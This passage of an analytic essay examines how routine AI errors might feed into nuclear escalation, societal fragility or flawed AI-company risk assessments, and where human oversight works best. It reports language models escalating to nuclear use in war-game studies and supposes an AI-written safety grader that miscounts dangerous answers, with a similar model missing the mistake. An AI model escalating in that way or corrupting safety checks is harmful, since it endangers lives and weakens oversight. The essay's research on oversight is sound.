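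None of the four cases shows AI errors accumulating into a strategic commitment. Robodebt was a strategic commitment, but it didn't involve AI. AI was involved in the Minab case, but there was no strategic commitment.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

All four cases are famous because they ended badly, so we cannot use them to estimate how often routine errors lead to disaster. Suppose armies make a million routine errors and ten of them lead to disasters. A historian who studies only those ten disasters will find a routine error behind each one, even though only one error in 100,000 led to disaster.

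Another problem is that an inquiry with enough time and access can find outdated records, missing caveats and ignored warnings behind almost any large decision, including successful ones. To learn which of these failings matter, investigators would have to check whether successful decisions had fewer of them, but governments seldom fund inquiries into decisions that went well.

The Kosovo campaign offers a rough comparison. Human Rights Watch documented about 90 incidents in which NATO attacks killed civilians, and only the embassy bombing caused a crisis with another major power. This is a weak basis for estimating a general rate, since it covers one air campaign and only errors that killed people. It does suggest that even a serious mistake usually doesn't escalate, unless it hits something a powerful state cares about.

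Famous cases can also make the problem look smaller than it is, because nobody may ever discover an error that provokes no crisis. Secrecy hides other cases for decades. The NSA took 41 years to publish the kind of evidence Hanyok used about the Gulf of Tonkin. American forces have used Maven for only about nine years, so similar evidence about it might still be secret.

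## Could such a chain of errors end in catastrophe?

A misread intercept has already contributed to one disaster, the Vietnam War, which killed well over a million people. By "catastrophe", writers on catastrophic risk usually mean something larger, such as a nuclear war or the collapse of institutions that billions of people depend on. Routine AI errors might contribute to that by helping to draw nuclear powers into a war, slowly wearing down a society's ability to absorb shocks, or leading an AI company to release a model that is more dangerous than the company believes.

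### From a misread convoy to a nuclear alert

Suppose that both states in the border story have nuclear weapons, and that one state's software detects lorries leaving the neighbour's missile base for repairs and mislabels them "launchers dispersing". Headquarters considers this alongside two other doubtful reports and, as a precaution, sends submarines to sea and spreads its bombers over more airfields. The neighbour sees these movements and disperses its own launchers, so the software's next report of launchers dispersing is correct.

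As with the brigade at the border, the reaction has made a false belief come true, so better sensors would no longer help. Whether the escalation continues depends on how likely each side is to respond to the other's last step. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of drawing a response, the chance of six responses in a row is under 2 per cent. If tension raises the chance of each response to 90 per cent, the chance of six in a row rises to 53 per cent. Mislabelling the same lorries is therefore far more dangerous in a crisis than in a quiet year.

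A similar chain of errors began in the early 1980s. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, started Operation RYaN, instructing officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in the British defence ministry. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports increased Moscow's fears. The KGB also had a computer model that reduced about 40,000 pieces of data to a single score for Soviet strength relative to the United States.

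In November 1983 NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Germany, noticed the alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. A secret 1990 review for the US president called this decision lucky, because Perroots had made it without knowing how worried the Soviet side might be. Historians still disagree about how worried it was. If Soviet leaders never took RYaN's reports very seriously, it is an example of doubtful signs accumulating without producing a commitment.

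### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported one American missile launch, then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

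Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and officers above him might also have doubted the alarm, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. The American warning system also had false alarms, from a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980. Both times, staff checked other sensors and found no missiles.

The officers who reported lit windows for RYaN each passed on one weak sign. Unlike Petrov, they had no second source to check it against, and assessing the overall situation was not their job. Perroots helped stop the chain by advising his own side not to respond. He could not have dismissed the warning as a false alarm, as Petrov did, because the Soviet aircraft really were on alert.

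### War games with language models

AI could also affect the advice leaders receive once a crisis has begun. Researchers have studied this by having language models play the leaders. An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models. In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations per model from each of three starting points, one of them neutral.

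All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the whole period. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat in the neutral scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them about 7 per cent of the time. These models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models.

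In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached the most serious levels.

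| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline.

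Payne's game simulated something close to accumulating errors by sometimes replacing a side's chosen action with a more extreme one. Only that side knew the change was an accident. All-out war occurred three times, twice after an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice to the highest level. But GPT-5.2 had itself chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, so the accidents completed escalations that were already nearly finished.

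Single questions produce much lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 short scenarios, about half of them on escalation, to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Each model chose to use them less than 2 per cent of the time.

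Repetition explains part of the gap between this and Payne's 95 per cent. Games in his tournament averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest must come from something else, such as the models or the rules of the game.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. A staff officer who asks only once can't tell that the next answer might be different. Asking again is an easy way to find out, but a consistent model isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

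As a crisis goes on, a model can also start choosing attacks that risk more civilian casualties. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models and scored their chosen attacks on this risk. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

### What the war games leave out

In Payne's game, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model trying to win therefore had a reason to escalate and little reason to concede. Payne considers a related objection, that the Cold War setting encouraged the models to act out a Cold War crisis. He answers that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. That is good evidence that the setting did not determine their behaviour, but the setting could still have made all three more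 aggressive.

A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Touchent, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them meant winning. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An army would write its own prompts and might train its own model, so its risk can't be estimated from these results.

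It is also hard to say whether the rates are high, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

The games also lack the staff, allies and lawyers who surround a real leader. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that outdated or corrupted data in such systems can lead to unintended escalation even with a human formally in control. They cite simulated nuclear crises in which models became more aggressive under time pressure. But those models played the president, which is a poor test of software that sorts intelligence for one. None of these experiments gave a junior analyst a false label and traced it up the chain of command.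 A better test would give two human staffs the same crisis, plant one false label in one staff's software, and compare their commanders' decisions.

### Damage that builds up slowly

A catastrophe might also happen without any single decision causing it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. In her account, AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption. Because the affected systems depend on one another, harm to one weakens the others. Each disruption leaves society less resilient, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

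Much depends on how quickly people repair the damage. Suppose disruptions add d units of damage every month, and people repair a share r of the existing damage. The damage then levels off at

d/r

If 1 unit of new damage occurs each month and people repair 20 per cent of the total, damage never rises above 5 units. If they repair only 5 per cent, it rises towards 20. A society that fails at 10 units would survive indefinitely at the faster repair rate but fail in the fourteenth month at the slower one. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore needs repair to be slow, or to become slower as damage grows. Repair can slow, for instance, when a power cut shuts down the telephones that engineers need to restore the power.

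The financial crisis of 2008 shows how routine judgments can reduce a system's resilience. Rating agencies judged one mortgage investment after another to be safe, using models that underestimated how many borrowers might default together if house prices fell across the country. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's gave one complex type of top-rated investment a 0.12 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28 per cent defaulted. Banks had set aside too little money to cover the losses. Greed and fraud contributed to the crisis alongside honest errors.

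The same crisis supports the main criticism of the accumulation argument, which is that people notice damage and respond. Governments rescued banks and made them hold larger reserves, and the world economy recovered. Societies have survived far worse, including the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population. The accumulation argument is also hard to test, because anyone can describe a new AI harm as a step towards collapse, and if no collapse follows, the threshold may be further away.

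Routine errors would probably play a small part in such a catastrophe. Most of the harms on Kasirzadeh's list come from people misusing AI or from AI doing what its owners want. Errors would matter most where many organisations use the same model to set their safety margins. If governments all used one forecasting system that underestimated the risk of crop failure, each might reduce its grain reserves slightly, and nobody would notice the combined shortfall until several harvests failed together.

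### Risk reports inside AI companies

An AI company makes a strategic commitment when it releases a powerful model, especially if it publishes the weights, which it cannot take back. It bases that decision partly on its own safety assessments, and AI increasingly does the work that goes into them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

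A model could write the program that grades a safety test and make a mistake that causes the program to count some dangerous answers as refusals. The resulting score could then go into a table, a summary of the table could describe the risk as low, and the company could release the new model. If a similar model checked the grading program, it might miss the mistake for the same reason the first model made it.

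The August report did leave a doubt out of its public version, which described the speed-up from AI in Anthropic's own research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

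In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is an example of Hill's qualification attrition, because the private version of the document included a doubt that the public version left out. The people who approve releases at Anthropic presumably had access to the private version, so the omission probably did not mislead them. A regulator with only the public version would not have seen the doubt, like the commander at the border.

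The underlying evidence was also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October as in an earlier period, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

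No published evidence shows that an AI-made error contributed to the understatement or to any company's decision to release a model. From the outside, the problem appears to have been how Anthropic summarised an uncertain estimate. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions something closer to a routine fault. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that sorts content and can screen for dangerous requests, and revised its earlier assessment of some chemical and biological risks upward, though no higher than "low". Nothing suggests that AI caused this gap either, but it is an example of a small technical fault going unnoticed in the basis for a high-level judgment.

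Outside reviewers can miss such faults if they see only the finished report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version when they assessed another part of the August document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they could test the reasoning but not the data. Testing the reasoning is still worthwhile. METR had earlier judged, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

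### Slow decisions and stubborn leaders

There is good reason to doubt that small errors often shape the largest decisions. Leaders make few such decisions, usually take time over them, and hear from people who disagree. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy's advisers talked for at least 43 hours, the length of the recorded meetings that Payne uses as a comparison. Even cyber conflict may move at network speed only at the tactical level, and more slowly at the operational and strategic levels, according to one proposition that Lohn (2025) collects from other scholars in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*.

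Leaders also ignore analysis, both good and bad. Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade in 1941. Paul Pillar, who oversaw US intelligence analysis on the Middle East before the Iraq war, argued in 2006 that the flawed intelligence had strikingly little influence on the decision to invade. If he was right, the decision might have been the same whether the 2002 estimate had been perfect or even worse than it was.

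This makes a complete chain less likely but does not rule one out. Long discussion helps only if someone questions the false premise. If there had been no missiles in Cuba, Kennedy's advisers could still have spent all 43 hours debating how to respond to them. A leader who ignores analysis can also ignore the officer who correctly reports that the supposed depot is a grain shed. And some decisions, like Petrov's, must be made within minutes, which leaves no time for discussion.

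### How likely is each catastrophe?

A nuclear war that grows out of a routine AI error looks unlikely in any one year, though the danger would rise sharply in a crisis. The events of 1983 make the early steps believable, but no known case connects an AI error to a nuclear alert. Shared AI errors seem more likely to make some institutions more fragile, but a permanent global collapse is the least supported of the three outcomes. A mistaken risk assessment at an AI company is the easiest to expect, since companies can produce one without AI. Whether it led to catastrophe would depend on how dangerous the released model was. METR and Anthropic both rated that danger low for the models of July 2026, but those ratings will not stay valid for long if capabilities are improving twice as fast as before.

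Nobody has a good estimate of these probabilities, because the historical record is too short. For 77 years, more than one country has had nuclear weapons, and there has been no nuclear war between them. If the risk had been 3.8 per cent a year, the chance of no such war would still have been about one in 20. The record is also compatible with a risk of 0.01 per cent a year. Both figures cover nuclear wars from any cause, not only those that start with an AI error.

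Simulations cannot yet make up for the lack of real data. Johnson points out in an article for CSIS that data on nuclear war is so scarce that AI systems would have to learn from synthetic simulations, so their predictions would depend on the designers' assumptions.

Estimating the risk link by link also fails. It would require the number of serious AI errors a year, the share that lead to strategic commitments, the share of those involving two nuclear powers, the share of those that draw a response from the other side, and the share of those exchanges that end in war. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction. Armed forces could narrow the range for the first two figures by counting their own errors and tracing which ones led to strategic commitments, but they keep most such records secret.

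## At which points does oversight work best?

Someone could have stopped the depot error at any of five points. A tester could have found the fault in the software's output, the analyst could have rejected the label, and the staff officer could have kept the 71 per cent figure in the summary. The commander could have asked for proof before moving the brigade, and the government could have brought the brigade home afterwards.

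No study seems to have compared checks at all five points. The last column of the table shows how much direct evidence there is for each.

| Oversight point | What a check can catch | Main cost | How it tends to fail | Evidence that checks help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's output | Mistakes that repeat, and labels the system is unsure of | Expert time, and some lost advice | Confident mistakes pass | Experiments on single decisions |
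| First human acceptance | Individual wrong labels | Time on every item | People stop looking, or copy | Experiments on single decisions |
| Handover between levels | Lost doubts, repeated sources, missing dissent | Longer reports | Nobody reads the additions | Cases show the harm, but the remedies are mostly untested |
| Moment of commitment | False premises, wherever they arose | Delay, and senior people's time | Reviewers consult the same records, or the leader has already decided | Mostly inference |
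| Review afterwards | Mistakes that events expose, and failing commitments | Disruption, and some good projects stopped | It comes too late | Experiments with mixed results |

A thorough check for errors that might lead to a strategic commitment probably works best just before the commitment is made, when a few people can test the handful of premises it depends on. This only works if they have evidence of their own. Simpler checks earlier in the chain are still useful, partly because they show how often the software is wrong.

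### Checking the AI's output

Checking a random sample of a system's outputs is a good way to discover correlated errors, which averaging can't remove, but a poor way to catch one particular mistake. Suppose the army's software labels 1,000 images a week and gets 50 wrong. An expert who re-examines a random 100 of them for ten minutes each needs about 17 hours and will typically find five of the mistakes. The false depot has a one in ten chance of being in the sample. But if 30 of the 50 mistakes have the same cause, such as a shed with wide doors and a gravel yard, the sample has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those 30, and an expert who recognises the pattern can search for the others.

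If the software gives a confidence score with each label, the army can also use the scores to decide which labels to check. A rule that sends every label below 80 per cent to a second analyst would have caught the depot error. A Swedish breast-screening trial of about 80,000 women, which published its first results in 2023, used a similar method. Software scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores, while one read the rest. This required 44 per cent fewer readings than having two radiologists read every mammogram, and it found at least as many cancers. An army would find it harder to choose a good threshold, because hospitals eventually learn which patients had cancer, whereas analysts may never learn what was in a shed. The rule would also let through a wrong label with a confidence of 95 per cent without a second check.

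Software can instead withhold a label when it is unsure. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, this recovered part of the accuracy clinicians had lost because of wrong advice, but they then left more conditions untreated. The experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues suggests that abstention could also make experienced analysts less critical of the remaining labels, including wrong ones given with high confidence. A milder option is for the system to express doubt in words. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance among people looking up information.

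CSET recommends that commanders specify when, where and for what purpose a unit may use a support system, that operators whose work involves lethal force pass an examination, and that units renew their certification regularly. These rules could stop a unit operating in a farming region at harvest time from using software trained on deserts. CSET does not report any trial of whether the rules reduce errors.

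### The first person to accept the output

An analyst can catch any mistake visible in the picture, but only by looking properly at every picture, which people may not keep up. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a study of radiologists in three hospital departments. In two of them, weighing the AI's findings against their own was so much work that the radiologists stopped taking the AI into account. This protects them from its errors but also wastes its correct advice. An analyst short of time could just as easily save effort by accepting all of the AI's findings.

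Airport security measures such lapses with software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener notices. An army could similarly plant a few labels it knows are false to learn what share of errors its analysts miss. It can't learn this from ordinary work without checking everything again.

The usual remedy is to add a second reviewer, but this gives the army little extra protection if the second reviewer often copies the first, as in the earlier calculation. To prevent this, the army can give the second reviewer the photograph without the software's label or the first analyst's verdict. The reviewer records a judgment and a level of confidence before seeing either one. If the three disagree, the shed stays "unidentified" until someone obtains new evidence.

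Some experimental evidence supports this order. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs that make people think before taking an AI's advice, including one that had them answer first. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, though people liked them less. But everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and some still gave up correct answers, so the second reviewer should be a different person, whose written judgment stands even if the first analyst changes their mind.

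Separate reviewers can also make the same mistake without copying each other if they consult the same records, as they did with the Belgrade embassy. Ideally, a second reviewer of the shed would use a photograph taken on a different day. Using another AI model is cheaper, but Kohli found that nine models can be only about as useful as two independent ones.

Independently reviewing all 1,000 images would take the army another 167 hours a week. Reviewing only the labels that somebody wants to put in a summary, perhaps 20 a week, would take just over three hours and would have included the depot label.

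### Handing a judgment to the next level

A check at the handover can catch what the summary has left out, which no analyst can see. The staff officer might have kept the caveat about the single unchecked image and added the sentence "The lorry assessment depends on this label." Together they take up about 20 words of a two-page document. The added sentence is more valuable because it stops the commander from counting the depot and the lorries as two separate signs.

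This check mostly takes up the reader's time, so it fails if every claim comes with a paragraph of caveats. A sensible rule, close to Hill's idea of what matters to a commitment, is to include a doubt in the summary if it could change the decision. A second person could then compare the summary with the original reports, looking only for such doubts. Software could do a first pass, although Belem and colleagues' results suggest it should copy the original wording instead of rephrasing it.

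People who doubt a decision also need a way to tell whoever approves it. A short note to the person who approved the Belgrade target might have done more than the doubts that one intelligence officer raised with colleagues. Such notes help only if they are rare enough for the approver to read, and even then the approver may ignore them, as senior American officials ignored the dissent about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

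In 1987 Staw and Jerry Ross advised companies to reward honest reporting as much as successful results, because bad news about a project tends to disappear on its way to the top. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested two of the pair's other recommendations but not this one, because testing it would have meant changing a firm's whole system of reporting. The Iraq estimate and Robodebt are strong evidence that losing doubts on the way to decision-makers does damage, but there is much weaker evidence that any particular procedure prevents this.

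### Testing premises before the commitment

Suppose 1,000 routine judgments feed into 20 proposed commitments. Spending ten minutes checking each judgment would take about 167 hours. If each commitment has five main premises, such as "there is a military depot near the border", spending an hour checking each of the 100 premises would take 100 hours.

The routine check finds more errors than the later check, but most of them would have had no consequences. If 50 of the 1,000 judgments are wrong and the routine check finds 60 per cent of them, it catches 30. Suppose only four of the 50 would become main premises of a commitment. The routine check stops 2.4 of those four on average. Suppose another six premises are false for reasons that no check of individual labels could reveal, such as a dropped caveat or a weak inference from sound reports. If the later check exposes 70 per cent of the ten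 false premises in an hour, it stops seven and takes three-fifths as long as the routine check.

In general, checking the premises stops more false ones if

c₂(a + b) > c₁a

where a is the number of false premises that began as routine errors, b the number that arose later, c₁ the share of routine errors that the early check finds, and c₂ the share of false premises that the later check finds. With the numbers above, the later check comes out ahead if it finds more than 24 per cent of the false premises. That sounds easy, but a reviewer who looks up the depot in the database that contains the false label will find it there. An hour with the same files could be worth less than ten minutes with the photograph.

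The case for the later check, at the point of commitment, gets stronger as software makes more routine judgments. Checking a million of them at ten minutes each would take 167,000 hours, roughly the yearly work of 100 people, while the number of commitments might hardly change.

Early checks are better where each error does harm by itself. At Minab, one wrong entry on a target list was enough to do harm without anyone building a strategy on it. Robodebt is less clear, because each wrong debt hurt someone, but nearly all of them came from the single premise that income averaging was lawful. Government lawyers had already rejected that premise, but a check made before a commitment helps only if the result reaches whoever authorises the commitment.

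Someone also has to identify the main premises. One way is to ask of each claim, "If this were false, would we still go ahead?" and spend the review time on those where the answer is no. A premise that everybody takes for granted may never make the list, as happened in 2002 with the premise that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Having an outsider write the list might therefore help, though this is a guess.

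Commanders may object that they have no time for any of this. But five people can test five premises at once, so the check takes an hour, and a brigade needs longer than that to load its vehicles. The delay does damage only if the premise is true. A check is worth the delay if

qcM > (1 − q)L

where q is the chance that the premise is false, c the chance that the check reveals this, M the cost of a mistaken commitment and L the loss from waiting when the premise is true. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the shed is not a depot, the check would reveal this 70 per cent of the time, and a mistaken deployment would cost $100 million. The check is then worth making unless an hour's delay would cost more than $30 million.

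The objection to waiting is sound when missiles appear to be on their way, because an hour's delay could do great harm. Oversight therefore depends on building, in advance, a second source of evidence that people can check within minutes. Petrov could ask whether ground radar confirmed the launches because the radar already existed. In slower crises, a leader can also begin with a smaller step, such as sending a drone and putting a brigade on notice.

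None of this will stop a leader who would go ahead even without the error. Lyndon Johnson probably would have escalated in Vietnam a little later even if someone had exposed the false Tonkin report in time.

### Limits and plans made in advance

A review after the commitment can correct both the decision and the record that caused the error. CSET recommends that each military unit appoint an officer to document AI faults and users' mistakes, as the services already do with accidents. In the border story, that officer could have sent the photograph of the harvesters to everyone who had used the depot label. This takes little effort and would help prevent a repeat, but it would not reverse the brigade's deployment.

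An organisation can decide in advance what would make it stop a project. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence about a losing project. Three worked best: making failure less threatening, setting minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and judging people on how they decided instead of on the result.

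A minimum target helps because people choose it before they have anything to defend. It should measure something that would look different if the premise were false. "Withdraw if there is no sign of an invasion within a month" is a poor rule for the brigade, because supporters will credit the brigade with preventing one. "Withdraw unless someone on the ground has confirmed the depot within 36 hours" is better, and it leaves time to bring the brigade back before the government announces the deployment.

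Limits can end good projects too. In the earlier example of a new product, stopping after one bad first quarter would end 60 per cent of the failures and 30 per cent of the successes. Stopping only if at least three of the first four quarters were bad would end 48 per cent of the failures and 8 per cent of the successes, but the company would have to fund every product for a year.

A looser alternative is to plan to think again. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017) had 83 people do a version of Staw's exercise. Some first made a plan: "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" After bad news, those with the plan gave less to the division they had chosen than those without it. In two further experiments, which used a card game based on poker with real rewards, people with the plan were again less inclined to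 stick to a failing course.

The plan doesn't specify what to think about or conclude. An earlier experiment that Doerflinger and colleagues describe suggests why this might be an advantage. People taking a knowledge test planned to respond to disappointing feedback either by switching strategy or by thinking about how their strategy was going. Those who had planned to switch did so even when their recent results were improving, while those who had planned to think switched only when their results were also getting worse. A fixed limit is harder to evade, but people who plan to reconsider take more of the evidence into account.

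These were short laboratory tasks in which changing course after bad news was supposed to be the right answer. It is unknown whether a minister would remember such a plan six months into a deployment, with allies watching. An organisation could at least schedule the review and name the person who will lead it.

### Accountability for process

Judging people by how they decided is the easiest of Simonson and Staw's remedies to write into an organisation's rules, but it has the weakest support. *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible and did not reproduce the effect. The researchers then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability. The *Deescalation strategies* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications records the replication attempt as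 a failure.

People can perhaps make almost any decision sound reasonable. An AI recommendation may make this easier, since "we consulted the forecasting system and followed its advice" suggests a careful process. Records of how people decided can still help an investigator later, but an organisation shouldn't rely on them to stop anyone from persisting with a bad decision.

The 2021 experiments were about accountability, so they don't count against minimum targets or making failure less threatening. But making failure less threatening has another problem, which appeared when Dunegan and his co-authors tested similar advice from Staw and Ross on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. The employees imagined that the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a customer and had spent $60,000 of it, and that a competitor now looked likely to get the sale.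 They could keep the remaining $40,000 or spend it for a 20 per cent chance of recovering the full $100,000. That chance was worth $20,000 on average, so stopping was the better choice.

Half of the participants read that they had made the original decision, and half read that a predecessor had. The researchers also described the decision either as good judgment that had turned out badly or as poor judgment. The table shows how many of the 118 who answered chose to spend the rest of the money.

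| Who made the first decision | Described as poor judgment | Described as good judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | 9 of 29 (31%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| A predecessor | 15 of 30 (50%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |

Reassured managers were more than twice as likely to carry on with their own failing project, although Staw and Ross had expected reassurance to free them to give up. Dunegan and colleagues found that reassurance made further spending seem less risky to managers. The researchers also worded the options differently for the two groups, so reassurance alone may not explain the effect. One group could "save the remaining $40,000", while the other had to "accept a loss of $60,000".

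The two findings may be compatible. Telling a manager "you won't lose your job over this" makes failure less threatening without saying anything about the project, whereas "you judged this well" could suggest that the project is sound. If that distinction is right, and nobody seems to have tested it, a government should promise not to punish the commander and say plainly that the depot was a mistake. Criticising the commander might also get the brigade home sooner, but other officers would see what happens to people whose errors come to light, and the next analyst with a photograph of harvesters might not report it.

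### Changing the decision maker

Staw and Ross also recommended that someone other than the original manager decide whether to continue. The same table gives this advice little support. Across both kinds of feedback, 50 per cent of the managers who had made the first decision carried on, compared with 45 per cent of the successors. A successor was less likely to persist than a manager who had received praise, but more likely than one who had received criticism. Dunegan and colleagues concluded that a firm may do better to keep the original manager and be blunt about the losses.

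Other experiments are more favourable to this remedy. It rests on Staw's original result, so the 2025 replication that partly supported that result also partly supports the remedy. In *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* (Lee, Keil and colleagues, 2024), students had one minute to circle as many of the letter "a" in a text as they could. Some set their own target, some received one from the experimenters, and others inherited one that another student had set and missed. They then divided two more minutes between the old target and a new one. Students allocated 71 per cent of that time to the old target if they had set it themselves, 60 per cent if they had received it, and 51 per cent if they had inherited it. In a second experiment, average willingness to continue was 85, 76 and 66 out of 100 for the same three types of target, in that order.

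Each experiment compared only about 30 groups of three, and the difference was clear only between those who set a target and those who inherited it. The successors had also never tried the task, so inexperience could explain part of the result. Lee and colleagues found that feelings of responsibility did not explain the gap, and they attribute it to people's motivation to reach goals they set themselves.

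A successor who identifies with the predecessor may lose this advantage. *Vicarious Entrapment* reports three experiments with 55, 54 and 33 students, who all inherited a failing decision. In the first, students who imagined what the original decision maker had thought and felt gave more money to the failing division than students who tried to stay objective. In the third, economics students who had just written about working with other people invested more than those who had written about working alone, although their training should have taught them to ignore sunk costs. The samples are small, and the first two results are only just significant. If the findings hold up, an officer from another command would be a better reviewer of the deployment than a deputy who helped to plan it.

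Changing the leader also takes time and loses knowledge, and in the middle of a crisis that could be worse than the bias. A less disruptive option is to leave the commander in charge and have someone else decide only whether to continue. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) support this indirectly. They found that people interpret new information in favour of their own earlier decision, which implies that someone else should assess it. Even pretending to be uninvolved in the earlier decision may help. In a study that Doerflinger and colleagues describe, groups playing city councillors repeatedly decided whether to keep funding a new kindergarten. Groups that had planned to "judge the project as neutral observers who are not responsible for earlier decisions" escalated less.

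### Successors who trust the same analysis

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the chief executive who backed the half-built factory. The successor has no pride at stake and knows to ignore the money already spent. But if the company's forecasting software overvalues the finished factory enough to make finishing look better than stopping, the successor will finish it. Any later chief executive who used the same forecast would make the same mistake.

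The preference account of escalation, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested in 2009, leads to the same prediction, because an AI analysis that favours the factory gives each newcomer a reason to like it.

However, an inherited AI recommendation may not be as binding as a personal decision. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* found that people were more likely to keep investing after their own choice than after a computer's, even when they knew the computer had chosen the best option. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for people's preferences. Letting software make the first choice might therefore weaken people's attachment to that choice. But the participants were reacting to a choice the computer had already made, whereas the new chief executive also receives the software's current forecast, which still contains the old error.

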